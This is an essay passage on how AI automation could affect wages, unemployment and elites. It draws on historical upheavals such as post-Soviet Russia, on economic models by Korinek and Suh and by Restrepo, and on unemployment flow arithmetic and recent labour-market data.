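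Hall guesses that a serious backlash would begin once unemployment had risen by two percentage points and people had a clear story blaming AI. By recent estimates, each extra point of unemployment reduces the vote share of the president's party by about one point, so a two-point rise would be enough to change the result of a close election. Hall calls the threshold arbitrary, and the vote estimates come from recessions in which output fell too. Starting from September's 4.2%, a two-point rise would take unemployment to a little over 6%, which is low by the standards of Spain or South Africa. The anger would spread well beyond the people who lost their jobs, because voters judge the economy by how their friends, neighbours and grown-up children are doing. Hall expects them to demand bans on AI in particular industries, a veto for workers over automation, and taxes far heavier than the ones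 AI companies have proposed for themselves.

Hall describes a change of policy, perhaps a drastic one, carried out through elections, while Turchin describes something closer to the fall of a regime. Turchin's index helps to show the difference. Laid-off workers would raise popular distress, and laid-off lawyers would raise competition among elites. The third term, the state's finances, could go either way. A government that successfully taxed the boom could easily pay both its police and the unemployed. One that kept relying on wage taxes while wages disappeared would face all three kinds of stress together.

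### What takes wealth from the rich

The broadest study of when elites lose their wealth is the historian Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler* (2017), which covers inequality from prehistory to the present. Scheidel found that large falls in inequality nearly always followed one of four violent shocks: wars that mobilised whole populations, revolutions that seized property, the collapse of states, and plagues.

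Each shock works differently. Plague kills workers, which raises survivors' wages. English labourers' real wages roughly doubled in the century or so after the Black Death. Revolutionaries take land and businesses. Mass war brings very high taxes, inflation, controls on rents and dividends, and physical destruction. In Japan the share of income going to the top 1% fell from 19.9% in 1938 to 6.4% in 1945. The biggest estates lost about nine-tenths of their value over roughly the same period, before the American occupiers began redistributing land.

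When a state collapses, nearly everyone gets poorer, but the rich fall further. Poor families live near subsistence and have little to lose. In earlier societies, the rich got much of their income from the state, through offices, tax collection, land grants and favours from the ruler, and they lost that income when the state fell. Their other property kept its value only while courts and soldiers protected it. Rome's great senatorial families had owned estates across the western Mediterranean. As the western empire broke up, they lost the distant estates first and then most of the rest. By the end of the sixth century, some Roman nobles were living on charity from the pope.

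Scheidel's list does not include economic slumps. He argues that financial crises rarely reduce inequality for long, because share prices recover and the rich can afford to wait. The top 1%'s share of American income fell after 2008 but had largely recovered within a few years. Violence doesn't always reduce inequality either. During the American Civil War, fortunes collapsed in the South and grew in the North. Still, if Scheidel is right, owners have much less to fear from mass unemployment itself than from what might follow it.

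Rulers and owners can also fare differently. Hitler's conservative allies lost control of him within months of his becoming chancellor. By July 1933 the Nazis were the only legal party, and in 1934 the regime murdered Schleicher. Most non-Jewish industrialists kept their firms and profited from rearmament. The state drove Jewish owners and professionals out of their businesses and posts and later murdered many of those who had not escaped.

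### Families that came back

Several recent studies have traced the descendants of fallen elites. The economists Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson used linked census records to study white families in the American South, where enslaved people had made up nearly half of all recorded wealth before emancipation. They compared households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different amounts of their wealth in slaves. By 1870, the households that had held more slave wealth were substantially poorer than the others. Their sons had almost closed the gap by 1900, and their grandsons had closed it completely by 1940. The most likely explanation is marriage into other prominent families and the connections that came with it, since inherited skills seem to have mattered less.

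China is a harder test, because the Communists set out to abolish the old elite. In the land reform around 1950 they confiscated landlords' property and killed perhaps a million people or more, and during the Cultural Revolution children from "bad" families suffered discrimination in schools and jobs. *Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina and colleagues, 2020) combined land reform records with modern surveys that asked people about their grandparents' official class. The revolutions erased the old elite's advantage for a generation, but the elite's grandchildren earn about 16% more than people from other families and have about 11% more years of schooling. Parents had passed on knowledge and attitudes to work and education even when they had no property to leave, and ties between relatives had also survived.

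An earlier Chinese collapse, the fall of the Ming dynasty in 1644, had much the same result. In *People versus Places*, Shiue and Keller (2025) followed family lines through the collapse and into the Qing dynasty that replaced the Ming. Elite families hit hardest by the destruction lost influence at once. But from the third generation on, their descendants did better than those of less damaged families, and over five generations the gains more than made up for the initial loss. They seem to have put more effort into the examinations for government posts, perhaps because an official career was harder to destroy than an estate. The places that suffered most did not recover in the same way.

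All of this evidence is about survivors, since a mainland Chinese survey leaves out the families of landlords who died without children or fled to Taiwan. The recovery was also fairly modest. A grandchild with a 16% pay advantage is a comfortable professional, while the grandfather may have decided who in the village got land to farm. By that measure, the family regained its standing but not its power, which the Communist Party still holds.

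### Is elite loss the mark of a real collapse?

The record for five upheavals shows how unevenly the losses fell on the different elite groups.

| | Rulers | Owners | Professionals and officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| US South, 1865 | Lost office, but their allies were back in control by 1877 | Lost their slaves, mostly kept their land | Mostly kept their positions |
| Russia, 1917 | Killed, exiled or powerless | Lost nearly everything | Many emigrated, and the new state hired many of the rest |
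| Germany, 1933 | Conservatives lost control within months | Most kept their firms, but Jewish owners lost theirs | Most stayed on, but the state dismissed Jews and opponents |
| Japan, 1945 | The occupiers purged about 200,000 people, but the emperor stayed | Lost most of their wealth | Civil servants mostly stayed |
| China, 1949 | Fled to Taiwan | Lost land and firms | Suffered repeated purges |

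Rulers lost in all five upheavals, as expected, since we identify an upheaval by the fall of a government. Owners lost heavily where someone took their property by force or a war consumed it. Professionals fared best, because the new rulers needed people who could run hospitals, railways and tax offices. The same was true when the Soviet Union broke up, and some of its officials had become owners by the end of the 1990s.

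Elite losses do not reliably show whether an economic model has broken. Japan's owners were ruined in the 1940s, but its people still lived from wages and were soon more prosperous than ever. Britain's landed aristocracy lost its dominance without a collapse, while Germany's owners kept their factories when the country's political order ended. In Russia and China the owners disappeared, but most city dwellers still worked for pay, with the state as their employer. All five societies still ran on human labour, so they are a poor guide to what elites would do without it.

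History supports the claim that elites would fall too, but only under some conditions. If mass displacement led to revolution or the collapse of the state, owners would probably lose a great deal, as they have before. But nothing in the record suggests that they would lose it merely because many people were out of work, and a government that kept its revenue and its army could protect them for a long time. Professionals may find it harder to recover than earlier elites did. The grandsons of Chinese landlords and the sons of slaveholders recovered largely through education, connections and good jobs, but a family that fell because the good jobs had been automated would have to find some other way back.

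## Could the model break while most people still have jobs?

Russia's economy shrank by 40% between 1991 and 1998, far more than Greece's did after 2008, but its unemployment rate peaked at about half the Greek rate. Most Russian workers kept their jobs but lost so much pay that wages largely stopped supporting household spending.

### Pay cuts in place of layoffs

Before Russia's reforms of 1992, which freed most prices and began to dismantle central planning, experts routinely predicted that a quarter of the labour force would be out of work. In November 1991 the labour minister forecast that about 30 million people would lose their jobs in the first year. But according to *Labor Market Adjustment* (Gimpelson and Kapeliushnikov, 2011), employment fell by less than 15%, or about a third of a percentage point for every point of lost output. Unemployment was 5.2% in 1992, took six years to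 pass 10% and peaked at 13.3% in 1998. IZA World of Labor's *The labor market in Russia, 2000–2017* puts the peak slightly higher, at 14% in 1999. Some economists suspected that the statistics were wrong, but researchers who recounted the unemployed under broader definitions got almost the same rates.

Real wages fell mostly because employers didn't raise pay to match soaring prices, so they didn't have to announce cuts. The biggest drops followed the freeing of prices in 1992, a currency crash in October 1994 and the government's default in August 1998. By the end of the decade the average real wage had fallen by about two-thirds on one measure and half on others. The true loss was probably smaller, because Soviet shops had often been empty and wages in 1991 bought less than the figures imply.

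Employers had other ways to save, so Russia had mass underemployment instead of mass unemployment. Bonuses and premiums made up more than a quarter of the average wage bill in 1998, and firms could shrink them when sales fell. By mid-1998 about two-thirds of wage earners were being paid late, and by the end of that year unpaid wages exceeded one and a half times the monthly wage bill. Firms also cut annual working hours by 12% in five years. In a typical year, between 6% and 15% of workers went on short time, and between 8% and 15% had to take leave with little or no pay.

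Firms had good reasons to keep workers. The labour code, inherited from Soviet times, made dismissals expensive. The minimum wage was usually under a tenth of the average wage, so almost nothing stopped pay from falling, and unemployment benefit was too small to be worth registering for. Workers who couldn't live on their pay quit. Between 16% and 25% of the workforce did so each year, while employers laid off at most 2.5%. The government preferred this arrangement because it saw high unemployment as politically dangerous.

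Pay fell less in central and eastern Europe, but more jobs disappeared. Poland's unemployment rate was close to 20% for most of the 2000s. Part of the reason is that a high minimum wage or decent benefits limit how far pay can fall, so falling demand for workers leads to unemployment. Where both are low, it leads to poverty pay instead, so a country could go through a severe AI shock without much change in its unemployment rate. Russia again kept most of its jobs in 2009, when output fell by 7.9% and employment by about 2%.

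It's reasonable to call the 1990s in Russia a break, or very close to one. The labour share fell sharply, the state ran large deficits and then defaulted, and the unions, to which most workers still belonged, did not stop the cuts. Ordinary policy failed to repair any of this for seven years. Then a cheaper rouble and rising oil prices revived the economy, and real wages roughly tripled between 1999 and 2007. Wages could recover because firms needed workers again as soon as they had something to sell. If automation were the cause, output would be rising all along, and higher sales would not restore the demand for workers.

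### The Soviet elite after 1991

The Soviet elite did fairly well out of this. Its core was the nomenklatura, the people who held posts controlled by the Communist Party. They and their families made up between 1% and 3% of the population. Aron writes in *Structure and Context in the Study of Post-Soviet Russia* that a third of the officials who held power in Hungary, Poland and Russia in 1988 still held the same offices in 1993. According to *New Top Elites for Old in Russian Politics* (1999), well over half of post-Soviet Russia's political elite came from the late Soviet one.

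Continuity was much weaker at the very top. The same article compared the 135 people there in late 1988 with the 98 there in 1996 and found that hardly anyone had moved directly from one group to the other. Many of the old leaders moved to lesser elite posts, and most of their replacements came from fairly senior jobs. That pattern has lasted. *Long Soviet shadows* (2022) traced the careers and families of the Putin-era elite and found that about 60% had nomenklatura origins, mostly in its middle and lower ranks. Business was more open to newcomers. *Postcommunist Oligarchs in Russia* (Braguinsky, 2009) examined the careers of the 296 most prominent early tycoons and found that 43% had a privileged Soviet background and the rest were outsiders.

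Lane (1997), in *Transition under Eltsin*, objects that counting former nomenklatura members poorly measures elite change, because they were never a single ruling group and had different interests and outlooks. That seems right, given that the category covered millions of people. The counts show that a well-placed class kept its advantages while most of the actual rulers lost their positions to people one or two ranks below them. *Why Russia's Democracy Never Began* goes further and argues that the old regime kept so much power that there was no democratic transition. Either way, a collapse in wages did not bring down the elite as a class, and the men at the top fell along with the Soviet state.

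### Why wages can rise for years and then collapse

Pay depends on scarcity, and labour has not always been scarce. In the account that Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, gives, land limited what farming societies could produce, and population grew until an extra worker earned just enough to survive. Industry reversed this. People could build machines much faster than they could raise children, so workers became the scarce ingredient, and output and wages in rich countries grew about twentyfold. The economists' model for that period is

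output = technology × F(capital, labour)

where F is a rule for combining the two. Under full automation it becomes

output = technology × F(capital, labour + machines)

The plus sign means that a robot or an AI system can now stand in for a worker. An extra person therefore adds no more than an extra machine does, and only the cost of making machines limits their number.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines the path to that point. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can perform all the tasks people can.) The paper divides work into tiny tasks that never change, and treats a new job as a new combination of old tasks. A prompt engineer, for instance, defines a goal, writes an instruction, reads the result and decides whether to try again, all of which people did before chatbots. The paper ranks tasks by complexity, measured by the computing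 power a machine needs to perform them. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a complexity threshold that rises as automation advances. Production needs every kind of task, and having plenty of one makes up poorly for a shortage of another.

Each advance of the frontier affects wages in two opposite ways. Cheap machine work raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But displaced workers crowd into those remaining tasks, which makes each worker less valuable. The crowding wins in the end, and labour stops being scarce once

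share of tasks automated = capital ÷ (capital + labour)

where one unit of capital can do as much of an automated task as one unit of labour. Korinek and Suh start their simulations with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour and 61% of tasks already automated. The threshold is then 4.6 ÷ 5.6, or 82%. Their formulas give the following results if automation advances and nobody builds any more machines.

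| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 40% | 1.27 | 1.15 | 91% |
| 61% (starting point) | 2.14 | 1.40 | 66% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 46% |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 | 22% |
| 82% or more | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |

Between the starting point and the threshold, output rises by 31% and the wage falls by 64%, which is close to what Russians lost in the 1990s. Nobody in the table is unemployed, because Korinek and Suh assume that wages drop until employers want to hire everyone. Past the threshold, people work alongside machines on the same tasks for the same return. Korinek and Suh also assume that one typical household owns all the capital and does all the work, so it gains as an owner what it loses as a worker. Most real households own too little capital to make up for the lost wages.

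In practice investors build more machines, which helps workers because each person then has more equipment to work with. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. With Korinek and Suh's values, it does in the long run as long as automation removes less than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year. Up to about 9% a year, faster automation even raises wage growth. Above 18%, wages drop to the floor and stay there. Investment can keep up in the long run only if some human tasks, however complex, always remain.

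In their simulations, the outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds and whether it reaches every task. When machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish, output and wages both grow at about 2% a year, much as they have for a century. When automation reaches every task within 20 years, wages rise a little, then collapse before the process is complete. When it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In both of these faster cases, the economy ends up growing by 18% a year while wages do not grow.

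A fourth simulation has a burst of rapid automation followed by a long tail of hard tasks. Wages collapse early, and investment doesn't make labour scarce again until about the ninth year, so the break would be temporary.

The exact percentages depend on values chosen for illustration, and some of the other assumptions matter more. If production also needs something nobody can make more of, such as minerals, investment can raise output only so far, and even slow automation eventually lowers wages. With a fixed resource that accounts for 10% of income, wages in the 1% scenario peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as judges and priests. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Deliberately slowing automation would also help workers,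 but the lost output would grow over time. If people differ in skill, a shrinking group of superstars could earn more and more while most workers' pay collapsed. Well-paid professionals could end up in either group.

### Tasks that resist automation

Some economists expect a much slower change because a few tasks that are hard to automate can hold back the rest. Suppose a product needs ten different tasks of an hour each, and machines learn to do nine of them at no cost. One hour of human work now produces ten times as much as before, but output can't rise further until a machine learns the tenth task. Workers do very well in the meantime because they provide the only thing still in short supply. Economists call this an O-ring process, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

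The standard reference is a 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which Korinek and Suh drew on for their slow scenario. According to Cunningham's summary in *Taking AGI Literally*, steady automation is compatible with ordinary growth if each task depends strongly on the others, although automating research could make growth explode. Cunningham also lists Gans (2026), Jones (2025) and Jones (2026) as predicting modest effects on growth. The growth researcher Matt Clancy adds that experiments take time and regulation slows adoption.

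Cunningham replies that a task only people can do is a sign that AI can't yet do everything. On that reading, these papers forecast the period before full automation, and their numbers are modest because they assume it is decades away. This is a fair point about growth, but not about wages, which reach their lowest point in the table above while people still do 18% of tasks. Tasks that resist automation protect pay only while there is enough capital to keep workers scarce in them. The O-ring argument is therefore a good reason to expect wages to rise for some time, but it can't rule out a sharp fall later, and the earlier rise makes that fall hard to predict. With ten units of capital per worker and tasks that depend more strongly on each other, wages in Korinek and Suh's model seem to grow exponentially until about 80% of tasks are automated, then drop by about 85%.

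### What a worker is worth when a computer can do the job

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that with enough computing power (compute), AI can eventually do any kind of work, including the resistant tasks, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. He divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. Energy, food and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics are probably supplementary.

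Every bottleneck ends up automated. If people alone did one of them, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew, so it would become more and more valuable until it paid to use compute there too. Some supplementary work may stay with people, but only because they already do it so cheaply that automating it would waste compute. From then on a worker is worth the compute that he or she saves. No employer will pay more than the cost of having a machine do the work, so

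wage ≤ price of compute × compute needed to do the same work

Suppose a job needs 10^17 operations a second, which is in the middle of the range of estimates Restrepo cites for the human brain, and one machine performs 10^15. The employer would need 100 machines to replace the worker. If a machine costs $1 an hour to run, the wage can go up to $100 an hour, or $200,000 for a year of 2,000 hours. If it costs one cent an hour, the ceiling is $1 an hour, or $2,000 a year, even though the worker is just as skilled and works just as hard. Better software would also lower the ceiling, by cutting the number of machines needed.

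A wage of a dollar an hour would matter less if everything else became cheap too. In Restrepo's theory, the price of compute, measured in goods, eventually settles at a fixed level, so wages settle too, though he can't say at what level. A poverty wage is most likely when food, housing and energy depend on land or other resources that stay scarce while compute gets cheaper.

Restrepo is fairly optimistic about total pay. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would earn what workers earned before AI. If the economy is efficient, moving them there can't raise total output, so they must already be producing at least that much outside. Total wages therefore can't end up below their level before AI. But this guarantee is weak, because the comparison is with an economy that had no computing power at all. Similarly, in Korinek and Suh's table, the wage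 after the collapse is the same as the wage with no automation. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He expects AI to help expand their supply, though.

The labour share goes to zero in any case. In the fully automated economy it can't exceed

human compute ÷ (human compute + machine compute)

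where human compute is the number of workers times the compute needed to replace each one. Four billion workers at 10^17 operations a second come to 4 × 10^26. World computing capacity was around 10^21 on the estimate Restrepo uses, so machines would have to multiply about 400,000-fold before the ceiling on the labour share fell to a half. A hundred times more compute would bring it to about 1%. Cunningham gets there far sooner by counting one high-end AI chip as one worker. On that basis there would be 100 million artificial workers in 2030, and if their number doubled every year, they would outnumber the human ones within six years. The gap between the two calculations is mostly a disagreement about how much compute it takes to do a person's job, and nobody knows the answer yet.

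Wages during the transition depend on what limits automation. If compute is the constraint, firms automate a task only once they have spare compute, and total wages rise smoothly throughout. If software is the constraint and compute is plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as they can. Pay for a skill can then jump up or down, and it always drops when the last task that needs it is automated. Workers in occupations that AI has not yet mastered would earn large temporary premiums.

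Preferences for human service could raise the ceiling, but Restrepo doubts that they are absolute. A patient may prefer a human therapist to an equally skilled machine, yet might switch to a superb machine that was always available and never tired. If making up for the missing human touch takes a lot of compute, therapists have a high ceiling rather than none. Cunningham thinks history is evidence against the opposite view, that some customers will always pay for a person because it is a person, since people gave up local tailors and musicians for factory clothes and recordings.

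### Comparative advantage and copying

Economists who doubt that AI will make people unemployable often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 100 contracts or bake 100 cakes in an hour, and a person can write one contract or bake four cakes. The machine gives up one contract for every cake it bakes, while the person gives up a quarter of a contract. Both gain if the person bakes and the machine writes, as long as a cake trades for between a quarter of a contract and a whole one. The person can then earn up to four contracts an hour, compared with the one they could write alone.

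The principle guarantees that some trade is worth making, but not that a person can live on the proceeds, because the calculation leaves out the cost of food and rent. In the example, a person's hourly income is worth less than what the machine makes in two and a half minutes.

The number of machines matters too. With one machine, an hour spent baking is an hour lost to contracts, and that loss makes the person's cakes worth buying. If the owner can run another copy for 50 cents an hour, it can bake 100 more cakes for 50 cents without taking any time from contracts. Competition pushes the price of a cake down to half a cent, and the person's four cakes earn two cents. This is the wage ceiling again, since the person saves 4% of a machine-hour, and a full hour costs 50 cents. Restrepo adds that the principle never required both sides to specialise. When one trading partner is far larger than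 the other, it makes both goods itself, and its costs set their relative price.

At two cents an hour most jobs would disappear anyway, because an employer has to find, supervise and insure a worker and correct mistakes, and each of these costs more than two cents. Minimum wage laws would also make such jobs illegal in most countries. Comparative advantage is therefore a poor guide to how many people would have jobs. In a country with a low minimum wage and low hiring costs, as in Russia in the 1990s, people might keep their jobs in name but need other income. Elsewhere, the same fall in the value of their work would cause mass unemployment.

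### Do the economists' models assume too much?

Kulveit has argued that most economists' models of a fully automated economy are irrelevant or misleading because they keep assumptions that only make sense for a human one. They treat people as the only consumers, although AI systems that owned capital and had goals might spend money too. They assume that people know what they want and that their wants stay reasonably stable, although a far more capable AI could shape human preferences much as parents shape a small child's. They also take secure property for granted, although ownership depends on a state that is willing and able to enforce it. Kulveit does not dispute the mathematics, but ten independent assumptions, each with a 60% chance of holding, would have only a 0.6% chance of all holding.

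The multiplication overstates the damage to the model because it treats the assumptions as independent and counts a conclusion as lost if any one of them fails, even if the conclusion didn't depend on it. The wage ceiling depends on very few of the assumptions. A buyer who wants the cheapest way to get something done will not pay a person more than a machine costs, even if the buyer is another AI system. If a government seized all the data centres, their income would go to the state instead of shareholders, but workers would still be competing with the same machines. Changing preferences matter more, because they could create or destroy demand for human judges, therapists and priests.

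Ordinary models also don't always lead to reassuring conclusions. Cunningham put AI that can do everything people can into the standard equations and got unprecedented growth. Calm forecasts mostly come from assuming that machines will remain tools that need people to use them. Kulveit also accepts that narrow models are useful if their assumptions are clearly marked and nobody presents them as forecasts of the whole future.

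The objection is much stronger against the claim that people would be fine without high wages. Korinek and Suh's typical household is protected because it owns the capital, and their model assumes that this ownership is secure. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income or treating compute as a public resource and sharing out the returns. Either would need a state able and willing to share the money, and the equations include neither condition.

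## How fast would displacement have to be?

Where pay can't fall far enough to keep everyone in work, people whose jobs disappear become unemployed. How many are out of work at any time depends on how fast workers lose jobs and how fast the unemployed find new ones. Economists combine the two rates in a short formula:

unemployment rate = s ÷ (s + f)

where s is the share of workers who lose their jobs each month and f is the job-finding rate. Imagine a labour force of 1,000 people with s at 1% and f at 25%. Unemployment settles at about 38 people, or 3.8%. Each month nine or ten of the 962 workers lose their jobs, and a quarter of the 38 unemployed, again nine or ten people, find one. If unemployment were higher, more people would find jobs than lost them, and it would come back down.

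The table below starts from that position and changes one or both rates overnight.

| Job loss per month (s) | Job-finding rate (f) | Unemployment after six months | After a year | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 2% | 25% | 6.9% | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| 1% | 10% | 6.5% | 7.8% | 9.1% |
| 2% | 10% | 10.7% | 13.9% | 16.7% |

Each month, unemployment closes a fraction s + f of the gap to its new level, where s is the monthly rate at which workers lose jobs and f is the rate at which unemployed people find them. When both rates worsen, that fraction is 12%, so unemployment more than doubles in six months and completes 90% of its rise in 18 months.

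A lack of places to go raises unemployment as much as a wave of layoffs does. Rearranging the formula shows why:

unemployed people ÷ employed people = s ÷ f

Halving f doubles the number of unemployed people per worker, as doubling s does, and the two effects multiply. In the last row, s has doubled and f has fallen to two-fifths of its old value, so there are five times as many unemployed people per worker as before. A low f is also harder on each unemployed person, because the average spell out of work lasts 1 ÷ f months. Here it lengthens from four months to ten, and in most American states unemployment benefit normally stops after six.

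Shimer (2007), in *Reassessing the Ins and Outs of Unemployment*, found a correlation of 0.99 between the formula's results and the actual US unemployment rate from 1948 to 2007. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago still uses the formula. Trading Economics' *United States Chicago Fed Hiring Rate for Unemployed Workers* gives the bank's estimates for February 2026 as 2.07% for s and 45.42% for f, which imply an unemployment rate of 4.4%, the same as the official rate that month. Both s and f are higher than the round numbers above, partly because the bank counts people who stop looking for work as leaving unemployment, but the ratio between them is similar.

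Weak hiring has also raised unemployment more than layoffs have in most recent American downturns. Shimer attributed about three-quarters of the fluctuations in unemployment since 1948 to changes in how readily unemployed people find jobs, and 95% of the increase in the recessions of 1991 and 2001. The Chicago Fed's *A Closer Look at the “Low-Hire, Low-Fire” Labor Market* (2026) attributes almost 80% of the rise in unemployment since early 2023 to slower job finding. Layoffs mattered much more in 2008–09 and 2020.

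The formula gives every unemployed person the same chance of finding work, a simplification that could matter a lot for AI. Shimer found that differences between workers explained little of the past swings, but automation would specifically displace people whose skills had lost their value. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *The Ins and Outs of Long-Term Unemployment*, show that people out of work for 27 weeks or more always find jobs more slowly than the newly unemployed. Some were less employable to begin with, and a long spell may itself put employers off. Since 2023 the gap has widened, which had previously happened only in recessions. If displaced workers got stuck in this way, f would keep falling as their numbers grew.

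### How much displacement makes mass unemployment?

Unemployment reaches 20% when the rate at which workers lose jobs (s) is a quarter of the rate at which unemployed people find them (f). If ordinary job loss stays at 1% a month and automation adds to it, the displacement rate needed to reach 20% depends heavily on how easily people find new work.

| Job-finding rate per month | Average spell out of work | Monthly job loss that gives 20% unemployment | Share of jobs automation would have to remove each year |
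|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 months | 6.25% | 48% |
| 10% | 10 months | 2.5% | 17% |
| 6% | 17 months | 1.5% | 6% |
| 4% | 25 months | 1% | None |

If displaced workers found jobs as quickly as in the starting example, automation would have to remove nearly half of all jobs every year to produce mass unemployment. That pace is hard to imagine, and the combination is unrealistic, because AI able to do half of all jobs would probably fill many of the vacancies too. If f were 4%, ordinary job loss would produce mass unemployment without any extra layoffs.

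A hiring freeze works slowly, though. With s at 1% and f at 4%, unemployment takes more than a year to get halfway to 20% and nearly four years to get nine-tenths of the way. A government would have time to respond, but no single month's rise would be large enough to force it to. Mass layoffs in an economy that is still hiring do their damage within months. The worst case for policy is mass layoffs followed by a collapse in hiring, because the layoffs make unemployment jump and the lack of hiring keeps it high.

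### How fast jobs have disappeared before

The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied how competition from Chinese imports, known as the China shock, affected American factory towns. They compared 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007 by how much each area's industries competed with Chinese goods. The more exposed areas lost more factory jobs, other local employers did not make up the difference, and surprisingly few people moved away. The imports explained about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment over the period. Later work with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price included jobs lost at suppliers and other local businesses, and estimated the total loss between 1999 and 2011 at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs.

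The job losses from the China shock were small for the country as a whole. American employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in October 2026, a normal month, according to EdexLive's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026). At that pace, layoffs and discharges equal the China shock's total job losses in about six weeks.

| | Jobs lost | Time taken | Average loss per month | What happened next |
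|---|---|---|---|---|
| China shock, 1999–2011 | 2.0–2.4 million, under 2% of US jobs | 12 years | About 0.01% of jobs | Little national effect, but the hardest-hit places had still not recovered in 2019 |
| Great Depression, 1929–33 | About 24% of jobs outside farming | 4 years | About 0.5% | Unemployment was still 14.6% in 1940 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 million, about 14% | 2 months | About 7% | Unemployment fell below 7% by December |

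The losses in the table are not directly comparable with s, because they are net of hiring or, for the China shock, only the part that economists attribute to imports. Even so, the lasting damage was clearly not proportional to speed. The China shock was some 700 times slower than spring 2020, but it did more lasting harm to the places it hit because the jobs never came back and there were few others nearby. A laid-off furniture worker could in principle have moved to a city that was hiring. Moving might not help a bookkeeper replaced by AI, because the same work could be automated in every city.

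### Spring 2020

In February 2020 the United States had about 152 million jobs on company and government payrolls, and unemployment was 3.5%. By April, lockdowns and fear of the coronavirus had removed 22 million of those jobs. In the worst week, more than six million people filed new claims for unemployment benefit. The official unemployment rate reached 14.8%, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics thought the true figure was up to five points higher, because interviewers had recorded many people sent home from closed workplaces as employed. By that count, unemployment rose to as high as nearly 20% in eight weeks, close to mass unemployment. The Chicago Fed's hiring rate for the unemployed fell to 17.86% in May, the lowest in a series that starts in 2008.

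Congress passed the CARES Act on 27 March 2020, eight days after California issued the first statewide lockdown order. It sent most adults $1,200, added $600 a week to unemployment benefit until the end of July, and extended the benefit to self-employed and gig workers, who normally can't claim it. Small firms got loans that they did not have to repay if they kept their staff. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that about three-quarters of the workers eligible for ordinary unemployment benefit could collect more in benefits than they had earned in their jobs.

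Household income therefore rose while employment collapsed. By the government's first estimate, wages and salaries fell about 8% in April, but disposable income (what households have left after tax) rose nearly 13%. Spending fell almost 14% that month because there was little to go out and buy, and households saved about a third of their income. The US poverty rate, counting benefits, fell from about 12% to 9% over the year.

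No break followed, mainly because employers wanted their workers back. Nearly four in five people unemployed in April 2020 were on temporary layoff and expected to return to the same job. By the spring of 2022, unemployment was 3.6%. Most of the workforce kept earning and paying tax throughout, many by working from home. The government also borrowed very cheaply to cover a deficit of about 15% of GDP in the 2020 financial year. The Federal Reserve held interest rates near zero and bought much of the new debt.

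The episode is good evidence that a rich state can replace the wages of a seventh of its workers within weeks, but weaker evidence that it would do so for long. The $600 supplement lapsed at the end of July, with unemployment still around 10%, because Congress could not agree on what should follow. Inflation later passed 9%, and economists disagree about how much of that the relief caused. Workers displaced by automation would not be called back to their jobs, so the payments would have to be permanent, though higher output would make them easier to afford.

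### What slows AI down inside firms

An AI system able to do a job does not displace anyone until an employer reorganises work around it. Genre and Parpais (2026), economists at France's central bank, report that 67% of French firms with 20 or more staff were using generative AI early in the year, mostly in support functions such as administration. Only 31% of those firms had seen any gain in productivity. The obstacle firms cited most often, at 38%, was a lack of uses for it. Genre and Parpais conclude that firms now find it harder to turn AI into lasting improvements than to adopt it.

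French firms also worry about data protection, privacy and ethics, according to Mouabbi and Stumpner's *An AI Adoption Gap Among French Firms?* (2026). They analysed a survey of nearly 5,000 firms in twelve euro-area countries and found that French firms lagged behind the others in adopting AI, even after allowing for size and industry. French law also slows displacement by making it hard to dismiss permanent staff. Redesigning workplaces around a new technology takes time too. In 1899 electric motors supplied under 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about twenty more years to reach half. Many owners first installed motors in buildings laid out for steam engines, and the big gains came only with new factories.

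Better models are the most obvious of several things that could speed up displacement. *Credit Rating Firm Says the Economy Is About to Be Obliterated* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Egan-Jones, a small credit rating agency, argued in the autumn of 2026 that the latest models had become good and fast enough for widespread adoption. The agency's conclusion that disruption of the whole economy is all but certain goes well beyond its evidence, but its expectation that firms with few or no staff will outcompete established ones deserves attention. A new firm has no old workflow to redesign and no one to dismiss, so competition from start-ups could displace workers much faster than established firms' own plans suggest.

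A recession could also speed up displacement. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that since the mid-1980s almost all of the fall in American routine jobs, such as clerical and assembly work, happened in or around recessions. Firms seem to put off painful reorganisation until a slump forces it. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*, researchers at the Banque de France and the business school HEC think remote work also made tasks easier to automate, because it pushed firms to write down their procedures in digital form. Firms that relied more on remote work later adopted generative AI faster.

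### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence letter about how quickly AI could change the economy. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes its main claim, that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". The signatories warn that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and over a far shorter period. They list large-scale job displacement among the risks and big gains in living standards among the opportunities. They ask for incentives and institutions that steer AI towards complementing people, but don't recommend any particular policy.

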